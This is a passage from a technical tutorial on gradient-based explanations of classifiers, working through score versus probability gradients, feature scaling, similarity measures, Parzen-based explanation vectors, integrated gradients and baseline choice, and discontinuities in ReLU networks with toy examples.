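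Scaling also exaggerates small slopes near the peak of the probability function. Two inputs, one 0.01 to the left of the triangle's centre and one 0.01 to the right, have gradients only about 0.07 long, because the surface there is almost flat. But their unit-length vectors are (0.90, 0.43) and (−0.89, −0.46), which point in nearly opposite directions. A plot of equal-length arrows would show an abrupt change where the classifier's output hardly changes.

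### Score, probability and log probability

For the seedlings, the gradients of the score and the probability differed only in length. The same holds for the log probability in any logistic model with two classes. If f is the score of such a model, which equals the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), then

∇p = p(1 − p)∇f and ∇log p = (1 − p)∇f

All three gradients therefore give the same vector when scaled to unit length, but their original lengths follow different patterns. The table lists these lengths at three inputs to the triangle classifier, where all the gradients point almost exactly to the right.

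| Position | p | Gradient of p | Gradient of log p | Gradient of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left, (−1, 0.5) | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Vertical edge, (0, 0.5) | 0.49 | 2.43 | 4.93 | 9.74 |
| Inside, (0.2, 0.4) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 6.72 |

The input on the far left has the shortest gradient of p and the longest gradient of log p. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.00005 to 0.0005 counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Whether an input has a "weak" explanation therefore depends on which output is differentiated, p or log p.

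*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) plots such gradients for small neural networks trained on toy datasets with two features and two or three classes. The probability gradients were sharpest near the decision boundaries, while the log-probability gradients were more consistent within each decision region. The paper also plots the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities of all classes. For two classes this equals (1 − 2p)∇f, so it points towards the decision boundary from both sides and is zero on the boundary, where the gradient of p tends to be longest.

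Ross and colleagues compared these outputs because they trained networks with a penalty on gradients with respect to features that the network should ignore. Penalizing the gradients of log probabilities worked best. Summing over all classes was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at a decision boundary.

With more than two classes, the direction can change as well. A network usually computes a score z_c for each class c and converts the scores to probabilities y_c with the softmax function, y_c = exp(z_c) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ). From the derivative given by Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, we get

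∇y_c = y_c (∇z_c − Σᵢ yᵢ∇zᵢ)

The bracket is the gradient of log y_c, so the gradients of a class's probability and log probability still share a direction. The gradient of the class's own score is different, because the average over all classes is not subtracted from it. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and score gradients (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). The first class's score depends twice as much on the first feature as on the second. But the gradient of its probability is (0, 0.35), because the first feature raises all three scores equally and so cannot affect the classification.

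Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turn this into a general objection to score gradients. Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the score gradients in any way. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities but completely different explanations. This problem affects a two-class network with two separate outputs, unless we take the difference between them, but not a two-class model with a single log-odds score.

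Despite this objection, score gradients of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the scores also act as a rough model of what the inputs in each class look like. They trained image classifiers to strengthen or weaken this implicit model. Strengthening it improved the structure and explanatory power of the gradients, and weakening it did the opposite. However, one of the strengthened networks classified 72.2% of images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the original. A clear score gradient may therefore show what is typical of a class without showing what separates it from the others.

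*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from gradients inside an image network. The map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the map for that class's score and the map for each other class's score. A map made from the class's score alone can also highlight regions that support other classes.

The main argument for using scores rather than probabilities is that the gradient of the probability almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities but make an exception for methods with this problem. Scaling to unit length removes most of the difficulty if we only want the direction, because a very short vector has a direction just as definite as a long one's. Scaling fails only when the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

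Experiments have not settled whether to explain scores or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested attributions on networks with planted triggers. Results from gradient-based methods varied considerably between scores and probabilities, though the methods located the relevant regions better with scores. Grad-CAM and related methods did better with probabilities.

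In a Gaussian process classifier, the variance term can make the explanation vector point in a different direction from the score gradient, even with two classes. In the earlier example with a mean score of −2, the score gradient is (0.45, 0.89) and the explanation vector is (0.76, 0.65) after both are scaled to unit length. The angle between them is 23 degrees.

Baehrens and colleagues give another case in which the score is misleading. The score of a support vector machine with an RBF kernel levels off outside the data clusters, so in their example with one feature and two clusters, the slope has the wrong sign at the far left and far right. A common remedy is to convert the scores to probabilities with a fitted sigmoid curve, but a rising curve preserves the sign of every slope, so the wrong signs would remain. A Parzen window estimate corrected the sign in their example.

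### Units and standardised features

Changing one feature's units rescales one component of the gradient and so changes the vector's direction. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) with both features in metres. If we record the first feature in centimetres instead, a one-unit change in it has a hundredth of the effect, so the gradient becomes (0.01, 1). The unit-length vector changes from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.01, 1.00), although the classifier and its predictions are the same.

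The physical step changes even more. In the new units, a step of (0.01, 1) moves the first feature by 0.01 centimetres, or 0.0001 metres, for every metre of the second, whereas the original steepest step moved both equally. Surace and colleagues compare this to a mountaineer who looks for the steepest path by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. The method works if the map is accurate but gives the wrong route if the map stretches or shears the landscape. A map of a mountain can be checked against real distances, but there is no such standard for comparing a degree of temperature with a litre of water.

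The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each component of the gradient is then multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, and gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation. If the first feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the second of 2 metres, the gradient (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 2). Measuring the first feature in centimetres gives the same result, because its gradient component is then 0.01 and its standard deviation is 10, and their product is still 0.1.

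Standardising makes the explanation depend on the dataset. If temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree in a greenhouse and 8 degrees outdoors, the same classifier gives the same seedling a temperature component eight times as large when we standardise with the outdoor data. Surace and colleagues point out that normalisation in general replaces one arbitrary choice with another. But for explanations the new choice has a clear meaning, because changes of one standard deviation are common in the data.

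Scaling an explanation vector to unit length keeps its features in the same order because every value is divided by the same positive number. Dividing the values by different numbers can change the order. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) examines such a case, in which a time series is cut into segments and each segment's Shapley value is spread over its time points. A segment of 100 points with a value of 1 has more total influence than a segment of 10 points with a value of 0.5, but only a fifth as much per point. Normalising by segment length generally improved the explanations when the segments were uneven and made practically no difference when they were equal.

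Moving the zero point of a feature's scale changes input times gradient but not the gradient itself. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks for handwritten digits that computed the same function, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but input times gradient gave different attributions. Changing the size of the unit has the opposite effect. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the feature's value by 100 and divides the gradient by 100, so input times gradient stays the same. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both quantities because it moves the zero point and changes the size of the unit.

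Some measures of importance don't depend on the features' units. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) measures how much a model's accuracy relies on each feature. It proves that rescaling a feature in a linear model doesn't change this reliance, though it does change the feature's coefficient. The measure is global, so it doesn't explain single predictions.

### Comparing an explanation with the correct answer

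Toy problems often supply a correct vector, and an experimenter then needs a number for how close an explanation comes to it. The cosine of the angle between two vectors ignores their lengths. Euclidean distance takes the lengths into account. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the features. Suppose the correct answer is (3, 2, 1):

| Explanation | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Rank correlation | Rank correlation of absolute values |
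|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 3.37 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 0.93 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.91 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 2, −1) | 0.86 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (−3, −2, −1) | −1 | 7.48 | −1 | 1 |

The first explanation has exactly the right proportions, but by Euclidean distance it is worse than the second, which ranks the wrong feature first. Cosine similarity is highest for the first explanation and slightly higher for the second than for the third. Rank correlation is higher for the third than for the second, although the third greatly exaggerates one feature. It is also perfect for the fourth, which has the wrong sign for the last feature.

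If we scale all the vectors to unit length, Euclidean distance and cosine always rank the explanations in the same order, because the squared distance between two unit-length vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Scaling discards the vectors' original lengths, which is sensible when the correct answer specifies only relative importance, but wrong when an explanation is supposed to predict how much the output will change.

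*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* warns that evaluating explanations against a known answer is highly sensitive to the similarity measure. It leaves the best choice open, but favours rank correlation for tabular data, since users usually see the features sorted by importance, and considers cosine similarity better suited to text and images.

Rank correlation is too coarse for a toy problem with two features because it can only be 1 or −1. If the correct answer is (0.51, 0.49), an explanation of (0.49, 0.51) gets −1 despite being almost perfect. Rank correlation is also undefined when the two features count equally, as they should along the hypotenuse of the triangle.

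A high cosine is also more likely to arise by chance when there are few features. Two random vectors have a cosine above 0.9 about 14% of the time with two features, 5% of the time with three, and practically never with the 142 features of the mutagenicity study. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects cosine for high-dimensional data because random vectors there are nearly at right angles, and prefers correlation. This objection is weak, because the near-right angles make a high cosine unlikely to arise by chance. Pearson correlation is itself a cosine, calculated after subtracting each vector's mean, and behaves in much the same way. The paper also takes a more useful precaution, counting the features whose signs disagree before calculating any correlation.

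Many evaluations discard the signs. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by absolute attribution to measure how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. It uses Spearman's measure for overall trends and Kendall's for individual explanations. Kendall's measure counts the pairs of features in the right and wrong order. In the backdoor benchmark, gradient-based methods consistently needed absolute values to do well. Absolute values suit a test in which the correct answer marks only which features are relevant. But in the triangle, they would remove the difference between the hypotenuse, where both features should decrease, and the right-angled corner, where both should increase.

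Other kinds of normalisation change the direction of an explanation as well as its length. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods on image classifiers, takes absolute values and rescales them so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1 (min-max scaling). This has little effect on proportions when an image contains many pixels with values close to zero, but it turns both (103, 102, 101) and (3, 2, 1) into (1, 0.5, 0). With two features, it always produces a 1 and a 0 unless their absolute values are equal, so the gradual change from one dominant feature to two near the corner of the triangle would disappear.

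One evaluation in *AttributionLab* divides positive attributions by the largest positive value and negative ones by the absolute value of the most negative one. This is meant to stop large attributions from pushing recall, which measures how much of the correct answer an explanation finds, above 1. But it also turns (4, 2, −1) into (1, 0.5, −1), which gives the least influential feature the same magnitude as the most influential one.

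Dividing by the largest absolute value preserves direction, but *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that it adds noise to comparisons between attribution maps. The maximum depends on a single pixel, and for normally distributed values it grows with the number of pixels. The Euclidean length uses every component, and dividing it by the square root of the number of components gives a value that stabilizes as that number grows.

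These choices affect some real comparisons and barely affect others. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared two attribution methods' explanations of the same sleep recordings. Cosine and Pearson correlation usually ranked the recording channels similarly. Spearman correlation fell when peaks shifted slightly or differed in width, and it showed only weak agreement between the two methods on most channels.

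In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) compared explanations from 10,000 logistic regression models that distinguished tumours from normal tissue using 1,000 genes. The models differed in their training data and in the strength of regularisation, which shrinks a model's weights. Weakly regularised models tend to have larger weights, so their explanations would dominate an average if left unscaled. Bensmail therefore scaled each explanation to unit length before averaging and reported the 50 highest-ranked genes.

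The single model that best matched the averaged explanation had the same typical regularisation strength whether explanations were divided by their Euclidean norm, sum norm or largest component, or their ranks were averaged instead. The range of regularisation strengths included in the average mattered much more. Explanations from strongly and weakly regularised models had an average cosine of 0.83, but the average explanations from the two ends of the range shared only about 34 of their top 50 genes.

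## Points where the gradient is zero or misleading

An explanation vector of length zero has no direction, so it cannot be scaled to unit length. At other points, the gradient can clearly point in the wrong direction. Toy problems with one or two features reproduce both failures, and their correct answers are obvious enough to check the proposed remedies against.

### A score that falls outside the data

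The two-cluster example of Baehrens and colleagues, in which the score of a support vector machine slopes the wrong way outside the data, is easy to work by hand. The machine labels an input by the sign of its score, and a simplified score needs only two bell curves of width 1, a negative one at −2 and a positive one at 2:

f(x) = e^(−(x − 2)²/2) − e^(−(x + 2)²/2)

The correct explanation is the same everywhere, because a larger x always makes the positive class more probable. The table compares the slope of this score with the slope of a Parzen window estimate, which uses the same two bell curves differently.

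| x | Score | Slope of score | Parzen probability | Slope of Parzen probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.9997 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.14 | −0.27 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000005 |

The classifier labels x = 4 correctly, but the slope of its score there is −0.27, which would mean that a larger x counts against the positive class. The slope turns negative just to the right of 2, so about half of the positive cluster would get an explanation with the wrong sign. A trained support vector machine has bell curves centered on several training points, so its slope can turn negative further to the right.

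To the right of x = 2, both curves fall, but the negative one falls faster, so the positive curve's share of their summed height keeps rising. This share is the estimate, and it equals s(4x), where s is the logistic function. Its slope is positive everywhere but tiny at x = 4, which is reasonable for an input far from the decision boundary.

The estimate is just as certain at x = 100, where there are no data. Far from the training points, the Parzen estimate usually approaches 0 or 1, whereas a Gaussian process classifier returns to one half. The sign of the Parzen estimate's gradient is correct here because the true probability also keeps rising.

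### Explanation vectors from labels alone

Baehrens and colleagues build Parzen-based explanation vectors in four steps:

1. The classifier labels a set of points. These can be the training points, but since the classifier can label any input, the supply is unlimited.
2. Each point xᵢ gets a bell curve k(x − xᵢ) of width σ. The estimated probability of a class at x is that class's share of the summed heights, Σ_{i in class} k(x − xᵢ) / Σᵢ k(x − xᵢ).
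3. The width σ is the value for which the estimate's most probable class matches the classifier's own label on as many test points as possible.
4. The explanation vector at an input z is the derivative of the estimated probability that z's label is wrong. The label is the one from the original classifier, even if the Parzen estimate disagrees with it.

The formula that the paper derives for the last step simplifies to

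ζ̂(z) = q(1 − q) · (m_other − m_own) / σ²

where q is the estimated probability that the label is wrong. The vector m_own is the average position of the labelled points that share z's label, and m_other is the average position of the rest. Each point's weight in these averages is the height of its bell curve at z. The explanation vector therefore points from the nearby members of the input's own class towards the nearest members of the other classes.

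The formula also explains why the width matters so much. In the experiment with curved boundaries, minimising the disagreement over labels gave a width of 0.00069. The resulting vectors were useful on the class boundaries but zero inside each class, because q is practically zero there. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that this width most accurately imitates the classifier's labels, which are constant within each decision region, but they consider a larger width more useful in practice, such as 0.1, which gave good vectors inside the classes.

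The formula also explains the two directions that remained at a width of 1.0. The bell curves are then so wide compared with the unit square that all points have similar weights, so the two averages are close to the overall class averages wherever z is. Every vector therefore lies along the line joining the class averages.

Matching the classifier's labels can also fail to determine the width. In the two-cluster problem, a width of σ gives the probability s(4x/σ²), which has its decision boundary at zero for every σ, so all widths reproduce the labels perfectly. But the slope at x = 1 is 0.000002 for σ = 0.5, 0.07 for σ = 1 and 0.20 for σ = 2, so the length of a Parzen-based vector can depend more on the width than on the classifier.

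### The Iris test

Baehrens and colleagues tried the method on 150 Iris flowers of three species, each described by the length and width of its petals and sepals. They separated *Iris versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*, which together formed the positive class, using a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier gives a flower the most common label among the k training flowers closest to it. The votes change only in jumps, so an ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere and therefore useless.

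The classifier, trained on 100 flowers with k = 4, misclassified four of the other 50 (8%). The best Parzen estimate had a width of 0.26 and an error of 3%. The explanation vectors for both *setosa* and *virginica* pointed towards *versicolor*, and the most important features were petal length and petal width together. *Setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones, so a single explanation for the whole positive class would have mixed opposite reasons for not being *versicolor*.

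The measurements confirm this result, since average petal length is about 1.5 cm in *setosa*, 4.3 cm in *versicolor* and 5.6 cm in *virginica*. But this isn't a demanding test, because a Parzen-based vector is a difference between local class averages and should find such a difference whenever the classifier labels most flowers correctly.

The method also worked with many more features. For handwritten twos and eights, which have 256 pixels each, the estimate with a width of 10.25 disagreed with the support vector machine on only 2% of the test images. One training "two" was a dash included by mistake, and its explanation vector showed which strokes to add and remove. The vectors were less pronounced on test images than on training images.

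### What labels cannot distinguish

An explanation based only on a classifier's labels can be wrong about which features the classifier uses, as the example of the grower's two thermometers shows. If one classifier uses only the first thermometer and another only the second, they agree on every label in the data and so get identical Parzen-based explanations. The averages m_own and m_other each have equal readings for the two thermometers, so their difference does too. The explanation vector therefore gives both thermometers the same importance, which is wrong for both classifiers.

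The ordinary gradient would differ between the two classifiers, because it measures the effect of changing one reading alone. The Parzen estimate could also differ if the labelled points included artificial seedlings with unequal readings, on which the classifiers would disagree. The explanation therefore depends on which points the classifier labels in the first step.

### The middle of three clusters

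Making a *versicolor* flower's petals either smaller or larger can move it out of its class. Baehrens and colleagues discuss a toy version with three clusters in a row, where the middle cluster has a different label from the outer two. Only the horizontal feature, x₁, affects the label. The probability of the middle cluster's label peaks at that cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero, as it is at the centre of the triangle.

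With centres at −3, 0 and 3 and bell curves of width 1, the probability of the middle class is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(3x₁ − 4.5) + e^(−3x₁ − 4.5))

The probability that the label is right is 0.978 at the centre and falls to one half at about x₁ = ±1.5. The gradient is exactly zero only on the line x₁ = 0. The probability that the label is wrong has gradient (0.019, 0) at x₁ = 0.1 and (−0.019, 0) at x₁ = −0.1. Both gradients are small, but their only nonzero component is for x₁, the right feature.

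For the exact centre, where the gradient is zero, the paper proposes using the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the probability that the label is wrong. A small step ε from the centre changes this probability by about ½ εᵀHε. The second derivative is about 0.19 along the first feature and zero along the second. For a step of 0.5 along the first feature, the formula predicts a rise of 0.024, and the true rise is 0.028.

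The fixed-length step that raises the probability most follows the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which here lies along the first feature. Since ε and −ε give the same result, the Hessian identifies an axis but not which way to move along it. This is correct for the toy problem, because moving far enough either left or right changes the label.

We have to differentiate the probability that the current label is wrong, as the paper does. If we used the probability of the middle class itself, the eigenvalues would be −0.19 and 0, and choosing the largest would select the irrelevant feature.

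We also need the whole Hessian, because its diagonal can miss interactions between features. At (0, 0), the seedling classifier's gradient is zero, and so is its second derivative along each feature. But the mixed derivative is ¼, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is proportional to (1, 1). Temperature and water matter only in combination. For the 142 features of the mutagenicity study, the full matrix has 10,153 distinct entries.

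The Hessian doesn't help where the probability is flat, because the second derivatives are also zero there. Baehrens and colleagues suggest a wider Parzen window, which can work for points not too far from a boundary. It doesn't help at the centre of the three clusters, where the gradient stays zero by symmetry. With a width of 3, the estimated probability of the correct class at the centre is 0.45, so the centre would be misclassified. Baehrens and colleagues leave other approaches, such as measuring the distance to the decision boundary, to future work because they would probably need much more computation.

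### Saturation in a neural network

Many neural networks are ReLU networks, built from units that output max(0, z). Their scores are linear within each of many regions, so the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist and the Hessian of the score is no help. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one feature and one such unit to show the problem:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises with slope 1 until x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and input times gradient are both zero, although the output rose from 0 to 1 as x went from 0 to 2. This flattening is called saturation. It differs from the vanishing gradient of a confident probability because the score itself is flat here, so using scores instead of probabilities would not help.

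The zero gradient at x = 2 is correct for small changes, since moving x to 1.9 or 2.1 has no effect on the output. But it is a poor measure of whether x is responsible for the output being 1. Sundararajan and colleagues address responsibility with an axiom called sensitivity, which states that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom at x = 2 with the baseline x = 0.

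Saturation also occurs in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an image classifier as a black image gradually turns into a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then flattens, so small changes to the image have almost no effect on the output near the complete photograph.

### Integrated gradients step by step

Integrated gradients avoid saturation by using the slope along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution to feature i is

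IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1), and the factor in front is the feature's total change along that line. In the saturated network with a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, the slope is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. The average slope is therefore ½, and the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

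The attributions always add up to the change in the output. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes along the line is

df/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. This equality is called completeness. It implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature's attribution must equal the whole change in f.

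In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, ending at the input. For the saturated network the result is 1 − 1/m when m is odd, so 5 points give 0.80, 21 give 0.95 and 301 give 0.997. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output and adding points if they differ.

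Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that input times gradient is the same calculation with a single step and a baseline of zero. It uses only the slope at the input, which gives 0 for the saturated network. Using only the slope at the baseline, as a first-order Taylor expansion does, gives 2. The correct total is 1.

### Why a straight line?

Completeness also holds for other paths from the baseline to the input, but the attributions depend on the path. For example, suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is the seedling at (2, 0.5), whose score x₁x₂ is 1. If temperature changes first, the score stays at zero until water changes, so water gets the full attribution of 1. If water changes first, temperature gets it instead. The straight-line path gives each feature ½.

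Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight-line path with a symmetry condition. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two features equal each other in the input and in the baseline, they should get equal attributions. Among methods that use a single path, only the one that uses the straight line guarantees this.

Another option is to average over several paths, as the Shapley value does by changing the features one at a time in every possible order. The result can differ from that of integrated gradients. For min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

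"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" compares integrated gradients with DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output back through the network layer by layer. These two methods avoid saturation by using large, discrete changes instead of gradients. However, the chain rule doesn't hold for discrete changes in general, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. Integrated gradients give both networks the same attributions because they depend only on the function, not on how the network implements it.

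A finding in a chemistry model supports the method better than the axioms alone do. Several atoms in a molecule got identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the network's architecture, which treated atoms identically if they were of the same type and had the same number of each type of bond. The attributions had led them to a property of the model that they could confirm by other means.

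### The choice of baseline

The main objection to integrated gradients is that the user has to choose a baseline, and the answer depends on it. For the saturated network at x = 2:

| Baseline | Attribution to x |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 |
| Average over baselines spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.25 |

A baseline of 1.5 lies in the flat region, so it gives zero, as the gradient does. Every row satisfies completeness, so we cannot use it to determine which baseline is right.

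Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for an object classifier. The second condition is necessary because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions could reflect the alterations as well as the input.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that such a baseline can still fail. Suppose a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and the baseline is zero for every feature. A blood sugar level of zero would put a patient in mortal danger, but its attribution would be zero because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Similarly, a black baseline gives no importance to black pixels, even those that belong to a killer whale.

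The article considers several alternatives for images, each with a drawback. The valid image furthest from the input avoids the problem with black pixels, but it contains a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. A random image can match the input at some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines reduces this problem, and the expected gradients method draws the baselines from the training data. It needs more samples to converge, and the user still has to choose a distribution. The article doesn't name a best baseline.

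In the three-cluster problem, a natural choice can go wrong. The table gives the first feature's attribution for the probability of the middle class. The second feature's attribution is always zero.

| Input | Baseline | Attribution to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Middle centre | Mean of the data, (0, 0) | 0 |
| Middle centre | Left centre | 0.97 |
| Right centre | Mean of the data, (0, 0) | −0.97 |
| Right centre | Left centre | 0 |

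For the middle centre, the input equals the mean of the data, so integrated gradients with the mean as baseline are zero, just like the gradient. For the right centre with the left centre as baseline, the probability rises and then falls along the line between them. The two changes cancel, so the method gives zero importance to the only feature that matters. This doesn't violate the sensitivity axiom, because the input and the baseline have the same output.

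Baselines from the opposite class avoid both zeros. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses them for microscope slides, taking patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline for slides with tumours. The paper rejects the dataset mean because it tends to favour the more common class, and random samples partly because they may come from the same class as the input. Averaging over all three cluster centres also works in the toy problem, but the attributions shrink in magnitude, to 0.64 for the middle centre and −0.32 for the right one. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews similar remedies, which average over baselines, construct sets of them or weight the candidates.

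### Recent disputes and tests

Researchers still disagree about whether the baseline should have a neutral output. *WOMBAT* (2026), which tests attributions on 14 hand-built networks for molecules, justifies a baseline of zeros on the grounds that all the networks then predict that no pattern is present. Cui and Fan reject requiring a neutral output as a general rule. Their example is an object detector that outputs class scores and the coordinates of a box around each object. A completely black image still produces boxes and scores, and an input that makes all the outputs zero is almost impossible to find. They would choose the baseline by the input alone and always interpret the attributions as explaining the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

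That interpretation is sound, since it follows from completeness. Their proposed measure of quality is less convincing. They judge an explanation by how closely its attributions add up to the difference in output, but with enough steps the error in that sum approaches zero for any baseline, so even the zero for the right-hand cluster would get a perfect score.

Tests that alter the input can distinguish between baselines, but they introduce another arbitrary choice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 images using the DiffID score, where higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean baseline and 0.304 with a blurred one. The paper's own method, which replaces the straight line with another path, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345. A third method, guided integrated gradients,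 beat the paper's method with the mean baseline but not with the other two.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) examined tests that replace the most important pixels and measure how the output changes. The replacement value is also a baseline. They proved that even for linear models, the choice of replacement determines which attribution method scores best. Replacing features with zero favours input times gradient and integrated gradients, while adding random noise favours the plain gradient.

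In the investment model 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, setting the earlier investor's two investments to zero removes more capital through the first than through the second. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each investment reverses the order, changing the capital by an average of 0.525 through the first and 5 through the second. Neither test can show that one method is better in general, because each measures the effect of a different kind of change.

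Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, avoid this problem by calculating a separate correct answer for each kind of method. Their toy problem is the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic solutions that trace out two lobes. They trained a ReLU network to predict the three variables a short time ahead. Because the equations are known, they could calculate the true gradient, the true gradient times the input and the true integrated gradients without using the network. The network predicts continuous values rather than classes, but the explanation methods are the same.

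The gradients were largest between the lobes, where a small change can send the system into the other lobe. Integrated gradients with the mean state as baseline assigned little importance to any variable there. The baseline is close to this region in the two variables that matter most for switching lobes, so those variables change little along the path from the baseline. This is the reverse of saturation, where the gradient is zero and the integrated gradient is large.

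The attributions fell into three groups, and each group matched the true answer for its own kind of method better than the others. The network predicted the system almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999), but Higgs and colleagues found that its explanations could differ most from the true ones where its predictions were best.

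## Abrupt changes of direction in piecewise linear networks

The gradient of a ReLU network can change completely between two inputs that are almost identical. Each unit is off and outputs 0 when its weighted sum z is negative, and is on and outputs z when z is positive. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a linear region, and the score has the same gradient everywhere in that region.

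A unit switches on or off at the border between two regions. Suppose its sum is z = w·x + b and its output enters the score with weight c. The unit adds cw to the gradient on one side of the border and nothing on the other, so the gradient jumps by cw. The score doesn't jump, because z is zero on the border and the unit contributes nothing there in either state. Since w is perpendicular to the border, the slope along the border is the same on both sides.

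In a two-class network, the explanation vector points in the same direction as the score gradient, so its direction jumps at the same borders. But its length also varies within each region.

For the triangle problem, ReLU units can exactly compute the score min(x₁, x₂, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which is positive only inside the triangle. Its gradient is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on which of the three terms is smallest. At (0, 0.1), near the right-angled corner, the gradient is (1, 0), whereas the gradient of the smooth hand-worked classifier was (1.83, 0.98). The three regions of constant gradient meet at the centre, where the smooth gradient was zero. The nearby inputs (0.32, 0.34), (0.34, 0.32) and (0.34, 0.34) are within 0.03 of one another, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) respectively.

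### The larger of two features

The simplest example with two features comes from Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. Their function is max(x₁, x₂) for features that are never negative, and a two-layer ReLU network computes it:

f(x) = max(0, ½max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½max(0, x₁ + x₂))

The first two inner units together give the absolute difference between the features, and the third gives their sum. Half the difference plus half the sum is the larger feature.

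At (1.01, 1.00), the first and third inner units are on, and the gradient is ½(1, −1) + ½(1, 1) = (1, 0). At (1.00, 1.01), the second and third are on, and the gradient is (0, 1). The output is 1.01 at both inputs, which are only 0.014 apart.

Montavon and colleagues compare three explanations of this function. Sensitivity analysis squares each component of the gradient. Simple Taylor decomposition expands the function around a nearby point where the output is zero. For a ReLU network without constant terms, like this one, it reduces to input times gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units that produced it, then divides each unit's share among its inputs, in proportion to their positive contributions.

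At (1.01, 1.00), the output of 1.01 consists of 0.005 from the first inner unit and 1.005 from the third. The first unit passes its 0.005 to x₁ because only x₁ has a positive weight in it. The third splits its 1.005 in the ratio 1.01 to 1.00, which gives 0.505 to x₁ and 0.500 to x₂. The totals are 0.51 for x₁ and 0.50 for x₂.

To measure continuity, Montavon and colleagues look for the pair of inputs whose explanations R differ most for their distance:

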